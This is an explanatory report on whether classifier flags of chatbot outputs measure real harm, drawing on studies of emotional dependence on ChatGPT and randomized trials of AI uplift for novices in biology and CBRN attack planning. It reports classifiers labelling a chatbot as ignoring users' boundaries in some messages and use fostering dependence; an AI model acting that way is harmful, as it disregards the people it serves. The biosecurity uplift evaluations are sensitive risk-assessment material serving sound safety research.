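Emotional dependence on a chatbot is easier to study than a cyberattack, because researchers can ask users about it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed users and ran 25 automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Each classifier is a language-model prompt for detecting a sign such as loneliness, requests for support, or pet names. Nobody read the conversations, to protect privacy, and OpenAI had tested the classifiers on only a small set of internal examples. The main evidence that the classifiers detect something real is therefore that their outputs agree with what users said about themselves.

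Survey respondents who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often than those who didn't. The survey received 4,076 responses, but this comparison covers only about 400 people because it includes only respondents whose conversations were mostly in English. Heavy users of the voice mode triggered every classifier more often than randomly chosen voice users did, and triggered some more than twice as often.

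The researchers also ran a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe in full. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the study. Chance determined whether participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether they discussed personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The classifiers and the questionnaires agreed on some comparisons but not on others:

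| Comparison | Classifier flags | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Longer use rather than shorter | More | More dependence and problematic use, less contact with people |
| Lonelier at the start rather than less lonely | More | (Loneliness is itself the self-report) |
| Text rather than voice | More in the chatbot's messages | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use |
| Personal topics rather than free choice | More | Less dependence and problematic use, but more loneliness |

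(The reported outcomes in the last two rows are for equal amounts of daily use.)

The last row shows the clearest disagreement between the classifiers and the effects on people. Conversations about treasured memories triggered the classifiers most because they naturally contain more emotion, but the people who had them ended up slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Phang and colleagues also found that participants who started out lonely triggered more flags, but they found no similar pattern for those who reported high dependence early in the study.

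Scores for the quality of the replies would have been misleading too. Fang and colleagues used further classifiers to detect supportive and improper behaviour by the chatbot. The classifiers labelled 47% of text messages and 43% of engaging-voice messages as empathetic. They labelled the chatbot as ignoring the user's boundaries in 3% of text messages and 14% of engaging-voice messages, though Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice may simply have interrupted people, as happens in spoken conversation. A developer with only these scores would prefer text, but for the same amount of daily use, people in the engaging-voice group were less lonely and less dependent than those in the text group.

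In live traffic, most of the original classifiers triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The trial, which randomly assigned participants to voice or text, found no such difference. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. A developer who relied on live flag rates might therefore have attributed to voice mode a difference between the people who chose voice and those who chose text.

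The trial relied on self-reports, and 28 days may be too short for serious dependence to develop. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatting left people better or worse off than not chatting. Participants chose how long to chat, so the link between heavy use and bad outcomes may partly reflect the kind of people who became heavy users. Voice users chatted for longer, so comparing the groups at equal use removes any effect that voice had by keeping people talking.

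### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model can do very well on written tests without helping a beginner much. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether o3 and other leading models could help people with almost no laboratory experience do practical work.

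In one study, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had access to a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were randomly assigned to two groups, one that could use language models and the internet and one that could use only the internet. The tasks represented parts of the process for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model. The models ran without safety classifiers.

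Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, so the trial was too small to provide much evidence about completing all three. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Because completion rates were low, the researchers added an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that language models made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference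 just short of statistical significance.

The participants who used the models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 60,000 in total. A detector with a strict biology policy might have flagged thousands of the replies, while the internet group would have produced no flags. But the difference in completed work between the groups was small and uncertain, and people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

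These results apply to models from mid-2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to participants only in the last weeks of the study. Later models may give more reliable help.

### What other trials have found

Models seem to help novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which made them about three and a half times as accurate. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On long written questions about virology, people with models did no better than those without.

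*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, contrasts this result with Hong and colleagues' trial, which it still cites for physical laboratory work. It suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. If so, the same reply gives some readers more uplift than others, and a detector that processes only the reply can't measure that difference.

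*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between alarming text and measured uplift. Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights asked people with limited training to plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a model from the start, another had only a search engine, and a third planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

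The instructions sometimes received expert-level ratings across these domains, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. High ratings were therefore not enough to show uplift. However, a grade for a written plan is still a proxy, and the lack of confirmation in the other domains doesn't prove that the model was no help there.

Developers' own trials are harder to interpret. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the whole pattern may be noise.

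The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection found no statistically significant difference between the two groups and concluded that neither model offers material uplift. The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because every participant used a model, so neither model was compared with the internet. A small trial can also easily miss a real difference. Reflection says that laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

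### Flags without harm, and harm without flags

The biology trials suggest that a correctly flagged reply may do little or no damage because the information is available elsewhere, the reader lacks the practical skill to use it, or the reply is wrong. The chance of completing an attack is also the product of the chances of completing each stage. If a would-be attacker already has a 50% chance of completing the planning stage, perfect planning advice can at most double the overall chance of success, which remains very small if a later stage almost always fails. Anterola and colleagues add that this protection may weaken as automation makes laboratory work easier.

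Harm can also occur when detectors flag very little. Fang and colleagues found that, among heavy ChatGPT users, non-personal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than conversations on topics the users chose. The non-personal conversations covered subjects such as budgeting and history, which gave the emotional classifiers little to detect. This is only an association, and the extra dependence may be too mild to count as harm. But a detector could miss any harm of this kind, because it would come from how much people relied on the chatbot and not from what a particular reply said. Phang and colleagues warn that the effects of repeated use may not be visible in a single conversation, or in the conversations at all.

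### Policy violations as an early warning

A developer can still defend counting policy violations because the counts are available immediately. Emotional dependence may take years to show, and nobody should wait for a biological attack to find out whether a model helps with one. If a model starts giving detailed weapons instructions ten times as often, the developer has good reason to act without knowing how much the instructions would help an attacker.

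Anterola and colleagues use similar reasoning for cyberattacks. They propose that a developer strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the simulated network attack at all, and say this rule would stand even if their dollar estimates changed. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But a single success is enough to meet that requirement, so it doesn't rule out a lucky run.

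The defence is strongest for harms that can happen only through a harmful reply. In the four-factor formula, the added harm is zero if $p$ is zero, whatever the uplift and the damage. A very low rate of weapons instructions, confirmed by human review, is therefore reassuring, but a high rate is less informative. Gupta and colleagues found expert-level instructions in domains where they could not confirm uplift, so a detector that used only the text would probably have raised some false alarms. A developer may reasonably accept false alarms when the possible harm is catastrophic, as long as nobody reports the number of alarms as an amount of harm.

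Classifier flags are weaker evidence about emotional dependence. Few flags may not mean little dependence, because dependence can grow through ordinary conversations. More flags may not mean more dependence either. If ChatGPT's users had moved from open-ended to personal conversations, flags would have increased greatly, but the trial suggests that dependence would have fallen slightly. The classifiers were better at identifying groups who deserve attention, such as lonely people and the heaviest users, which could help a developer decide whom to survey or offer support.

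Detector flags can serve as an early warning only if they come before the harm, and a correlation between flags and self-reports over the same month doesn't show that they do. A better test would be whether flags in a user's first week predict an increase in dependence by the fourth, among people who started out equally dependent and used the chatbot for equally long. The OpenAI and MIT trial collected the conversations and questionnaires needed for this test.
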